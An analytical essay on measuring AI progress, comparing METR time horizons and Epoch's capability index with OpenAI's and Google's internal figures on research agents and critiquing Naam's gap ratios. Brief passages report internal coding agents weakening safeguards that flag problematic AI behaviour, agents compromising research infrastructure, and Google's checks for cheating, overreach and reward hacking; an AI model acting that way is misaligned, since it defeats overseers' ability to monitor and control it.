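In its own units, the index has mostly risen in straight lines. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary language models and by 14 a year among reasoning models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024.

The line therefore has a bend, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024 and estimates as a 90% speed-up. Epoch AI also found a 40% speed-up in METR's horizons in October 2024.

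Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more thoroughly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of progress, including a straight line, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It then checked how well each curve, fitted only to earlier models, predicted the results of models from the next six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on ECI, METR's log horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other.

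Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so the data do not establish which curve to extend into the future. The fourth measure, from a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, had no speed-up. Epoch suggests that WeirdML's restrictive format, which allows an AI five attempts and no outside tools, has not been a focus of recent training. Epoch also warns that the other three measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

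In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The 2024 bend came from OpenAI. Anthropic's trend bent in late 2025, also to roughly twice its earlier slope, and was nearly straight before and after. On this reading, each company sped up once rather than accelerating continuously.

A steady rise in ECI becomes exponential growth when converted to a time horizon in hours, because the conversion formula doubles the horizon for every extra $k$ points. At 14 points a year and five points per doubling, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. The curve in a converted chart therefore adds no information about the shape of progress beyond what the straight ECI line already showed.

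### Whether capability has units

Lewis argues that neither the straight line nor the exponential is the true picture, because capability has no scale with equal units. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but going from 130 to 140 on ECI may not be as big an improvement as going from 150 to 160.

In ECI, the logistic formula sets the size of the steps. It is a conventional choice, and others fit about as well. Lewis cites a comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where the logistic curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% had almost identical $R^2$ values (0.864 and 0.868). He accepts that the chart's broad trend would hold under a different formula.

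Naam thinks a worse problem is that people design new benchmarks to tell the current best models apart. Many benchmarks released in 2024 tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as reasoning models appeared. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. If the tests shifted towards what the new models were good at, the index could have started rising faster without a matching improvement in general ability.

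Lewis makes a related argument about METR's horizons. The shortest quarter or so of METR's tasks are single actions, and most of the rest are multi-step jobs. Models' progress on the suite speeds up at about the point where they finish the single actions and start on the multi-step jobs. Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step job 61% of the time, but at 98% per step it completes the job only 36% of the time. So steady improvement on single steps could look like acceleration. If so, ECI and METR's chart agree about 2024 partly because they share a flaw.

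Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. The same data would appear if AI progress really had sped up and the new tests were more precise. But the explanation does fit the lack of a speed-up on WeirdML, which Epoch explains differently.

Lewis argues against treating the hours on METR's chart as units of capability, although they look more like real units because an hour is a fixed length of time. He says that adding a constant amount of difficulty to a task multiplies the time people need for it. On METR's tasks, each extra 6 percentage points of total score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Treating hours as units of capability would also mean that the ten weeks of work between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 produced a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined.

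This affects how to read Naam's ratios, because an AI with a horizon 33 times as long is not 33 times as capable. At five ECI points per doubling of the horizon, it would score about 25 points higher. That is still a large gap, slightly more than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (our calculation).

Forecasters can partly answer Lewis, because predicting when AI will be able to do a month of research unaided does not require equal units. To estimate the date when the horizon passes a month, they only need a scale that puts models in the right order and follows a predictable path. The lack of equal units is a bigger problem for claims that progress has doubled or is accelerating, which are the claims people most often make from ECI.

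### If the index is the wrong measure

One objection Naam answers in his addendum is "ECI Might Not Be the Ideal Measure." By our reconstruction, his essay already contains a partial reply. Naam did not invent the conversion, which other people use to claim horizons of many hours. If it is unreliable, their charts are wrong, as his title claims.

But if the conversion is unreliable, it cannot show how far real work lags behind METR's tests, because nobody would know what METR would have measured. The ratios of 33 and 41 would then count against the people who publish converted charts, but would be much weaker evidence about AI.

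### What AI 2027 projected

The AI Futures Project based much of its case on METR's work. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group calls METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." AI 2027, published in April 2025, used the 80% horizon. The commenter β-redex, in tdo's thread, read one line on its graph as reaching four hours at the end of 2025. During 2027, the same line reached tasks that take a person years.

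To get from minutes to years so quickly, the forecasters assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. If the first takes $T$ months and each later one takes a fraction $q$ of the time of its predecessor, then $n$ doublings take

$$T\,\frac{1-q^n}{1-q}$$

months. As $n$ grows, this approaches a limit of $T/(1-q)$, at which the horizon becomes infinite. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less. The best 80% horizon in spring 2025 was about 20 minutes, and it needs about 13 doublings to pass a working year of 2,000 hours. With these shrinking doublings that takes 30 months, which means autumn 2027. At a constant four months it would take 52 months and end in the second half of 2029. (The numbers are an illustration, not the group's own settings.) So about two years of the difference come from the assumption of acceleration.

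Cotra gives one reason to think the assumption is reasonable. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can split a month-long software project, and they nearly always split a project of several person-years. Very long jobs may therefore consist mostly of shorter ones. If so, an AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because workers benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months.

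β-redex thought in August 2025 that the data had already refuted the projection. GPT-5 had just come out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a jump to four hours by December seemed out of the question. The prediction about four hours was sound. But the graph itself was wrong, as the scenario's authors later admitted.

### How its authors graded it

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025 to measure a "pace of progress". At a pace of 65%, ten months of real progress equals six and a half months of progress in the scenario.

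Across the quantitative predictions, they put the pace at about 65%. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75% on a preliminary analysis. The individual results varied:

- **Coding tests.** The scenario had AI scoring 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- **Money.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion.
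- **Research speed-up.** AI's contribution to research was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start of 2025.
- **Task horizons.** METR's 80% horizon moved at 66% of the pace of the line on the published graph. Against the path that the group's model should have produced, the pace was 104%.

The horizon result complicates Naam's comparison with "the original AI 2027 scenario". If he used the published line, part of his 111-fold and 114-fold gaps comes from a graphing error. The AI Futures Project is to blame for publishing that error, but the corrected line would have tested its reasoning better.

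The forecasters chose what to count and graded themselves, which is a reason for some caution, but their method was relatively harsh. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, with a median of 84%, and they rejected that approach as a worse indicator.

At 65% of the pace, the scenario's year-long progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly. The group has since shortened its forecasts again, citing newer evidence from Anthropic.

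The grade and Naam's ratios imply very different delays. By our calculations, progress at 75% of AI 2027's pace left reality about four months behind the scenario on 1 September 2026, while a 111-fold gap in horizon, with a doubling every four months, would put it about 27 months behind. The results differ mainly because the graders compared the scenario's horizons with METR's tests, and Naam compares them with work inside companies. AI 2027 named METR's tests as its standard.

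Revenue is the best evidence in the grading that does not come from a test. Todd reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, while AI 2027 forecast $38 billion for its leading company at that date. Customers evidently find the models useful, but they could be using them for many short jobs rather than a few long ones, so revenue is weak evidence about horizons.

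### Forecasts that were too slow

Over the past two years, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In his October review, Todd compared several groups' predictions with what had happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

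| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

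The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated gains at low scores. Benchmark results tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as a much smaller one.

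In March 2026, Cotra corrected her forecast for task horizons. She considered the noisy 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and the model's results on individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. She now guessed that agents' task horizon at 50% success would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's.

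That correction may have been too large. If the "working week" in press accounts of METR's November update means 40 hours at 50% success, recent models are well past her January median of 24 hours but well short of her new guess. The new suite contains different tasks, so this comparison is rough.

Cotra also observed that agents already seemed to exceed 100 hours on a few jobs with very precise specifications, such as writing a compiler for the C programming language. This fits Naam's explanation for the gap. The same generation of models can have a horizon of weeks on fully specified work and a much shorter one on ordinary research.

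Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that he had thought there were fairly strong arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, which might have brought 50% horizons to eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with horizons doubling about every 135 days, but without any very large jump.

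Most of the surprises in Todd's review came from tests, revenue and mathematical problems with checkable proofs. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. A record of underestimating AI on benchmarks is a good reason to doubt predictions that benchmark progress will soon stall. It is a weaker objection to Naam, who does not dispute that the scores are rising but argues that office work has not kept up with them.

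## What OpenAI and Google measured on their own work

Only a company can see how well AI does on its own staff's everyday work. OpenAI has released two reports on how its researchers use AI agents, one on 6 September 2026 and another on 18 November. Google covers the subject in about five pages of its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

METR picks its tasks in advance and tests AIs on them, while OpenAI starts with tasks its researchers gave to agents in their everyday work. OpenAI then estimates how long each task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded.

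### How OpenAI marks the work

The September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, covers the coding agents that OpenAI's research organisation uses. OpenAI counts anyone in that organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its figures include most of this use but not all, because the tools change quickly.

An AI agent, the "agentic classifier", then decides whether each task succeeded. It needs evidence of what happened, which OpenAI calls a ground truth outcome. To use our own example, if a researcher asked for a program, the evidence might be that the program passed its tests or that the researcher wrote back that it had crashed. OpenAI leaves a task out of its success rates if the classifier can't tell whether it succeeded.

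Leaving out uncertain cases could change the measured success rate considerably. If a fifth of tasks had no clear outcome and the measured rate was 46%, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The bias could go either way. Open-ended research is harder to grade and probably harder for agents, so excluding it would raise the measured rate. But a researcher who is happy with a result may use it without comment, giving the classifier little evidence of success, and excluding those cases would lower the rate.

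OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need for them. METR timed people on most of its original tasks, but nobody at OpenAI repeats the tasks by hand to time them. If the estimates are noisy, some hard tasks end up among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, which makes success seem to fall less steeply with task length than it really does. The error could also go the other way, because a classifier with access to the agent's attempt may rate a task as long when the agent struggled with it.

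The estimates also depend on who is assumed to do the work. The September report specifies only "a human". *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a separate OpenAI paper about its coding agent Codex, estimates times for "an experienced human". Neither phrase specifies whether this person already knows the code. In METR's small experiment on its own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, so the same job could fall into a two-to-four-hour group if a newcomer does it and a half-hour group if a maintainer does.

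OpenAI's graph of success over time omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users. The minimum number of users stops a few enthusiasts from dominating a result. Fifty sessions is still a small sample. By our calculation, a 46% success rate from 50 independent sessions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, though most points presumably have many more sessions.

If success is also counted per session, a researcher who sets four agents on one problem and uses the only good answer gets what they wanted, but the success rate is 25%. A low success rate per attempt can therefore go with a high rate of problems solved. METR also counts each run separately, so this doesn't make the two sets of figures less comparable.

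### When a researcher steps in

The September report found that success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. But agents needed a lot of steering, especially on complex work. In more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months, a person had corrected or instructed the agent at least once while it was working.

So in September a task could count as a success even if a researcher had stepped in to help. The main figures in the November report count only tasks that agents finished without intervention. In a hypothetical example, researchers hand over 100 tasks and the classifier can't label 20. Agents complete 40 of the other 80, 22 of them with human help. The success rate for those 80 tasks is 50% if help is allowed and about 23% if it isn't.

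The stricter count is the right one to compare with METR's tests, where nobody helps the agent. It is less suitable for judging how useful agents are. If a researcher spends five minutes correcting an agent and saves six hours, the stricter count treats that task the same as a complete failure.

Researchers may also intervene when the agent hasn't made a mistake, because they change their minds, notice something in an early result, or remember a requirement they forgot to mention. Agents working on METR tasks don't face such changes, because their instructions are fixed from the start. Naam would call these changes part of the messiness of real work, and they probably are, but some of the resulting shortfall comes from the person giving the instructions.

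### The November figures

Two press accounts of the second report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and one from The Rundown AI, give the following rates for tasks completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones. The increases in both rows are too large to be sampling error. By our calculation, each would exceed its margin of error even if each of the four figures came from only 50 independent sessions.

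According to EconoTimes, OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the November figures can't safely be read as a continuation of the September graph. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the AI.

We can roughly estimate how much human help raises the agents' success rate. In the months before September, people intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the same was true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents finished alone were less than half of all successes, and the success rate with help included was above 70%. This is only a guess because the method changed between the two reports, which may not count interventions in the same way.

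These rates also describe a mixture of models. METR tests one model at a time with a scaffold it tuned, while OpenAI's researchers use whichever model they like. A researcher who still used an older model in October would have pulled the average down. OpenAI also changes the models and the software around them. According to EconoTimes, it listed shifts to more expensive models, and changes in model behaviour and agent software, among the possible reasons for higher spending on agents.

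### Which tasks agents do well

Success rates varied more by type of work than between the two ranges of task length. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and deliver their answers to users (inference and serving).

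Udinmwen (2026) writes in the TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". That is too harsh if the other 25% includes only tasks completed without intervention, as EconoTimes reports, because the 75% would then include any task that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it.

Task length may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of work. A training run can last for weeks, but a person may need only a few minutes at a time to check its graphs for trouble. Inference code has to be fast as well as correct, and a change in one place can affect the whole system, so a typical inference task probably takes longer than a typical check.

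The averages by length obscure large differences between types of task. An agent that succeeds 79% of the time on monitoring is already about as reliable as an 80% horizon requires at the usual length of those tasks, but its success rate on inference code is far below that. A single internal horizon for "AI research" combines both types, so it would change if the company's mix of work changed.

The September report also shows where agents do most of their work. OpenAI sorted the text that agents produced using a classification from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases:

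1. **Decide** what to work on and where to put resources.
2. **Design** research ideas and engineering plans.
3. **Build** code and datasets.
4. **Run** training, evaluations and hardware.
5. **Analyse** experiments and models.
6. **Communicate** findings and decisions.

In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. The amount of text is an imperfect guide, because a decision that redirects a whole project may take one paragraph while the resulting code takes thousands of lines. But the breakdown suggests that the success rates mostly describe building, running and troubleshooting, and contain little information about choosing what to research.

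Agents seem to have replaced some human effort in technical help. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now post questions in one of its main internal support channels, and that it knows of no other human-run channel that has taken on those questions. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall during 2026. One team stopped holding them and now spends the time improving its systems. This evidence is partly anecdotal, but it doesn't depend on an AI classifier or an estimate of human time.

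### Quality, ideas and side effects

A finished task isn't always a good piece of work. The Rundown AI reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", a common name for careless or bloated machine-made output. If a researcher accepts a clumsy program because it runs and tidies it up a week later, the classifier could reasonably record a success, and the success rate wouldn't reflect the extra work.

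The interviewees said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last. Such insights are hard to capture in a scheme that rates tasks by length. An agent might contribute a valuable idea during a session that ends in failure, or complete every task correctly without contributing one.

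Agents can also do damage while working on a task. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published an incident report on 20 October about two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The classifier might not mark down a finished task for something like this, depending on its criteria, but a reviewer who found the change later would not call the task a success.

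### What changed between March and October

The October figures cover different work from the March ones. OpenAI tracks its researchers' contributions in workweeks, as a proxy for where their effort goes. Contributions to safety and alignment grew 77% from January to September, the largest absolute rise of any research area. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI linked this to new hires, to staff who moved into safety, and to the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The new staff and the shift toward safety work will both change what people ask agents to do.

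The research environment changed too. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training containers (isolated environments for running software). It then restored the service with heavy restrictions. From 7 August, it required researchers to run Astra in higher-security environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and most of it moved to other models.

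The period covered by the 79% and 25% figures began on 1 August, during these events. Restrictions may have made some tasks harder for agents by cutting off tools or data, and may have kept the strongest model from being used on some of the work. We could learn little from either effect about what the AI could do under normal conditions, though real work also involves security rules.

Researchers were meanwhile using agents much more heavily. In mid-August, the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By October the average was 5.7 agent days per researcher, according to The Rundown AI, and over two thirds of them had, on average, four or more agents working simultaneously at the busiest point of the day. The median researcher's daily use was worth a little over $600 at OpenAI's list prices in August and $2,400 in October. For the heaviest tenth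 of users, the threshold rose from about $7,000 to $23,000. (These are valuations, not bills, since OpenAI doesn't pay itself the list price.)

More use of coding tools does not necessarily mean more research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post on the November charts, observes that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, while the use of coding tools had increased about tenfold since July. In September, OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter for August, but also noted that its supply of computing power had grown.

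Heavy use could lower the success rate. When researchers had to supervise a single agent closely, they lost an afternoon if an attempt failed. With several running in the background, they can try tasks that will probably fail. In response to a hypothetical question in an OpenAI survey, the median respondent would give up a large part of their team's staff or computing power to keep the agents, so agents can evidently be useful even with a success rate below half.

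What the figures mean at any one date also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. People usually delegate tasks they think an agent has some chance of completing. If researchers do this, the success rate on all research work would be lower than the rate on delegated tasks, and Naam's internal horizons would overstate AI's ability to do research in general. Some researchers may instead hand over whatever they are stuck on. OpenAI's figures don't show which habit is more common, but the small share of high-level planning suggests that researchers still do most of that work themselves.

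### Google's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon

Google treats the subject as a question of risk. The chapter on loss of control in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* includes a "holistic assessment" of machine learning research and development. The assessment sets out a threat model (an account of how harm might come about), then reports that there was no significant overall acceleration and that automation was partial, with humans still involved.

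The two findings are compatible. If AI made one fifth of the work ten times as fast and didn't change the rest, the whole job would take only 18% less time (our illustration). The overall speed would still depend mostly on the people doing the other four fifths.

The second finding resembles OpenAI's experience, where agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting but do little of the planning. Google's term "involved" is a looser standard than OpenAI's, though, because it covers both a person who approves a finished result and one who corrects the agent every ten minutes. OpenAI separates these cases by distinguishing tasks with an intervention from tasks without one.

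A company can also automate a component even if its agents have a short task horizon. If an agent reliably did ten-minute jobs but failed at most longer ones, the company could still use it for every routine check on its training runs, thousands of times a day, and truthfully say that it had automated the checks. Google's finding therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the short internal horizon that Naam attributes to Google.

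For Google's data, Naam links to the model card, Google's documentation page, for Gemini 4 Argon. He credits OpenAI with setting the standard for openness and says that Google "appears to be following". His figures for Google therefore deserve somewhat less weight than those for OpenAI, where several published accounts agree on the success rates.

Google's safety report also assesses the model for cheating, overreach and specification gaming, which is much the same as reward hacking. A company that relies on an automatic grader to measure its agents' work needs to know how often the agents do these things.

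### Where the 80% horizons come from

Press reports give OpenAI's task figures as success rates for bands of task length, without an 80% horizon. Naam seems to have calculated the internal horizons himself from the companies' figures, since his captions refer to a "central estimate" for each company and his essay has an appendix on how much the uncertainties matter. The captions imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

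It is possible to get close to his OpenAI figure using METR's curve. Place the two October bands at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, where success was 46% and 35%. The curve through those two points has a slope $\beta$ of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. Its 80% horizon is then

$$\frac{2.2\ \text{hours}}{4^{1/0.66}} \approx 16\ \text{minutes}$$

This is our reconstruction and may not be Naam's method. He may also have used figures for shorter tasks, since OpenAI's September graph had several bands. But our result is close enough to 12 minutes to show that his estimate is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's data.

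It also shows how fragile such a number is. If the two success rates were 47% and 34%, the 80% horizon would be 25 minutes. If they were 45% and 36%, it would be 9 minutes. Each case moves the rates by only one percentage point, far less than the classifier's likely error, yet one horizon is nearly triple the other. The 50% horizon stays between about 2 and 2.4 hours in all three cases because it lies close to the data. The 80% horizon lies far below the shorter of the two bands, so estimating it means extrapolating a long way along the fitted slope.

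OpenAI's slope is shallower than METR's, which is between about 0.77 and 1. This may be because agents are less dependable on short office jobs than on short test tasks. But errors in the estimates of human time would also flatten the curve, as would combining kinds of work as different as monitoring and inference code. Either would shorten the 80% horizon without any change in what the agents can do. Success rates for tasks of 5, 15 and 30 minutes, separated by type of work, would help show which explanation is right.

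The same curve can support a much more impressive claim OpenAI made in September, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extended to a task of 24 working hours, the October curve gives an agent about a one in six chance of finishing alone. The agent could therefore sometimes do three days' work, and presumably would do so more often with a person directing it. On tasks of around 15 minutes, the same agent would still fail one time in five.

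### What outsiders cannot check

Neither company has released the underlying records, so outsiders cannot mark the tasks again or make their own estimate of how long they would take. The main text of OpenAI's September report does not give the share of tasks OpenAI dropped as uncertain or how often its classifier agrees with human judges. A small hand-marked sample would do much to show how far the rest can be trusted. Google's two findings, as worded, do not quantify either automation or human involvement.

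Tasks that researchers never delegate to agents are a harder problem, because they leave no session to grade. To measure how often agents succeed across all of a company's research, someone would have to give them a random sample of its research tasks, including ones the staff expect them to fail. That would be expensive and would inconvenience the researchers.

The companies also define success differently. Anthropic's published index, which The Rundown AI contrasts with OpenAI's, counts work that Claude "led", meaning it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. A task could meet that standard but fail OpenAI's test because someone had intervened. In an appendix to his essay, Naam describes further data that would be useful. OpenAI has proposed that AI developers publish common indicators of progress towards RSI, but according to EconoTimes it has not given a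 date for its own next update.

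## How large the gap is at 80% success

Naam measures the gap in three ways, each time dividing a longer horizon by the one he estimates for work inside OpenAI or Google. At 80% success, the ratios range from 33 to 177.

Naam puts the horizon of the best models of 1 September at 26.7 hours, or about 1,600 minutes, and says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. That makes the internal horizons about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. We calculated the horizons in the last column from his other ratios, assuming he used these two estimates throughout.

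| What Naam compares with work inside the company | Ratio for OpenAI | Ratio for Google | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR horizon of the company's own model, converted from its ECI | 33 | 41 | 6.6 and 6.2 hours |
| The original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 | 22 and 17 hours |
| METR horizon of the best models of 1 September, converted from ECI | 133 | 177 | 26.7 hours |

Only the ratios of 33 and 41 test Naam's claim about real work, because they use the same AI on both sides. The ratio of 133 compares tasks at OpenAI with a better model than the one OpenAI is credited with. By the conversion, the better model's horizon is four times as long, so the ratio of 133 is the 33-fold gap multiplied by the fourfold difference between models.

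The AI 2027 ratios also combine two things, the error in a forecast and the difference between tests and office work. The scenario's authors were predicting METR's benchmark, and the 22 hours implied for the scenario is a little less than the 26.7 hours Naam gives the best models. So by his own numbers AI 2027 was roughly right about the thing it forecast. (The 26.7 hours is probably too long, for reasons that came up with the ECI-to-hours conversion. Against the 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model, the scenario was more than three times too high.)

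Naam's smallest ratio, 33, can be roughly checked without ECI. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon, estimated earlier at seven to ten hours from press reports of METR's November update, is 33 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes. This is weak support because the estimate relied on a guess about the success rate, but it suggests that the ratio is not just a product of the index.

A gap of this size would not be unusual either. METR (2026), in a January note on the limitations of time horizons by one of the original paper's main authors, reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on software tasks. Naam's claim is surprising because the gap would be between two kinds of technical work at an AI company.

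The rest of the comparison uses OpenAI's data, since its success rates are available by length of task.

### Whether an hour means the same thing

Naam's ratio is a benchmark horizon divided by an internal one, so anything that lengthens the first or shortens the second increases the ratio. If agents do worse in an office because office work is messy, the increase reflects the gap Naam set out to show. But if METR and OpenAI count hours differently, part of the ratio reflects only that difference in counting.

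The most serious problem of this kind is that the two sets of human times may be for people who know the project to different degrees. METR's hours are for a skilled newcomer, who took 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer in the experiment on METR's own code. OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for "a human". If that means a researcher who already knows the project, OpenAI's 12 minutes might be one to three and a half hours on METR's scale, and the ratio would fall from 33 to between 2 and 7.

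If the classifier's estimates are for a newcomer, no correction is needed. A partial correction is probably right, because a session contains the code and the request but gives the classifier no obvious way to determine how familiar the researcher is with either. The experiment was also small and covered only fixes to one organisation's code. Still, this ambiguity could account for most of the gap, and it can only make Naam's ratio too high.

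METR's other choices about timing matter less. METR notes that employees of AI companies would be faster than the people it hired, so the ratio is again too high if OpenAI's estimates are for its own staff. ErnestScribbler estimates that counting the failed human attempts METR leaves out would raise its horizons, and therefore the ratio, by 28 to 47%.

Noise in OpenAI's estimates makes the ratio larger too, because it flattens the curve and so shortens the internal 80% horizon. The error needn't be large. Suppose the true slope at OpenAI were 0.86, which is the METR slope that makes an 80% horizon one fifth of a 50% horizon. If the lengths of tasks typically differ from the average by a factor of four, estimates that are typically wrong by a factor of about two would flatten the slope to the 0.66 reconstructed from OpenAI's October results. With the steeper slope, the internal 80% horizon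 would be about 27 minutes instead of 16. (This is a standard approximation for errors in a predictor, applied to made-up spreads.)

METR's own long tasks have a milder version of this problem. METR acknowledges that it has no timed human attempts for most of them, so at lengths of many hours both sides of the ratio depend heavily on estimates.

### Prepared tasks and delegated ones

METR's tasks are tidier than office work, which makes them easier for AI, and training widens the difference. Any task that a program can mark can also be used for reinforcement learning. METR points out that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, it would have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard. Training on similar tasks lengthens the benchmark horizon and raises the ratio, which is a fair point in Naam's favour.

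Task selection on both sides also lowers Naam's ratio. Benchmark designers mostly write tasks that current models can't do but might manage in a year or two. METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and machines, but if it still tends to pick tasks that are hard for AI, its horizons are too short. If OpenAI's researchers mostly delegate work they expect an agent to manage, the gap between METR's tests and *all* research at OpenAI is also larger than Naam's ratio.

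METR and OpenAI also grade work differently. METR uses programs that test only for specific things. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it graded their work as a whole instead. Code might pass every test and still be too badly written to merge. OpenAI's classifier can take a researcher's later complaint into account, so it probably catches some failures that METR's tests would miss, which raises the ratio. But any sloppy work it passes because nobody complained lowers the ratio.

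Excluding uncertain outcomes could raise or lower the ratio, and OpenAI's mixture of models probably raises it a little. Naam's "model-matched" estimate assumes that the company used a particular model or set of models. If many researchers were using something older, the benchmark figure in the ratio is too high for the work it is compared with.

### Unclear instructions and help along the way

METR gives its agents complete instructions, but researchers often leave out details because they know what they mean and can add the rest later. An agent told to "find out why the loss jumped last night" may not know which run to check, where the logs are, or how certain the explanation has to be. A human colleague would ask, but if an agent asks and the researcher answers, OpenAI's classifier might count the exchange as an intervention.

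Unclear instructions therefore shorten the internal horizon and raise the ratio. Some of the resulting failures reflect a real weakness. METR's researchers read through failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and noticed that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information. But none of METR's tasks let the agent talk with a person, so they don't measure how well an agent does when it can ask for clarification.

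How interventions are counted has a much larger effect. If tasks in which a researcher helped were counted as successes, October's 35% success rate on the four-to-eight-hour band would rise to 70% or more, judging by the intervention rate OpenAI reported in September. A curve with the same slope as before that passes through 70% at the middle of that band has an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours. The gap between that and 6.6 hours is less than threefold.

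The result could easily be off by a factor of two, and it can't replace the comparison with METR, whose agents get no human help. But it shows how much a little human steering narrows the gap.

Some interventions happen only when a researcher changes the goal, so the rate under METR's conditions would be above 35%. Naam's ratio is therefore too high by an unknown amount.

Other interventions do rescue the agent. The 2025 paper categorized 32 failed runs of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and in half of them the agent had abandoned the task too early. In an office, somebody can tell it to keep going. Newer models may give up less often, but the example shows that a person can sometimes fix a real lapse in reliability in a few seconds.

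### The choice of 80%

Naam's choice of 80% makes the gap look larger than it does at 50%. It also makes the estimate depend on results far from those OpenAI has published.

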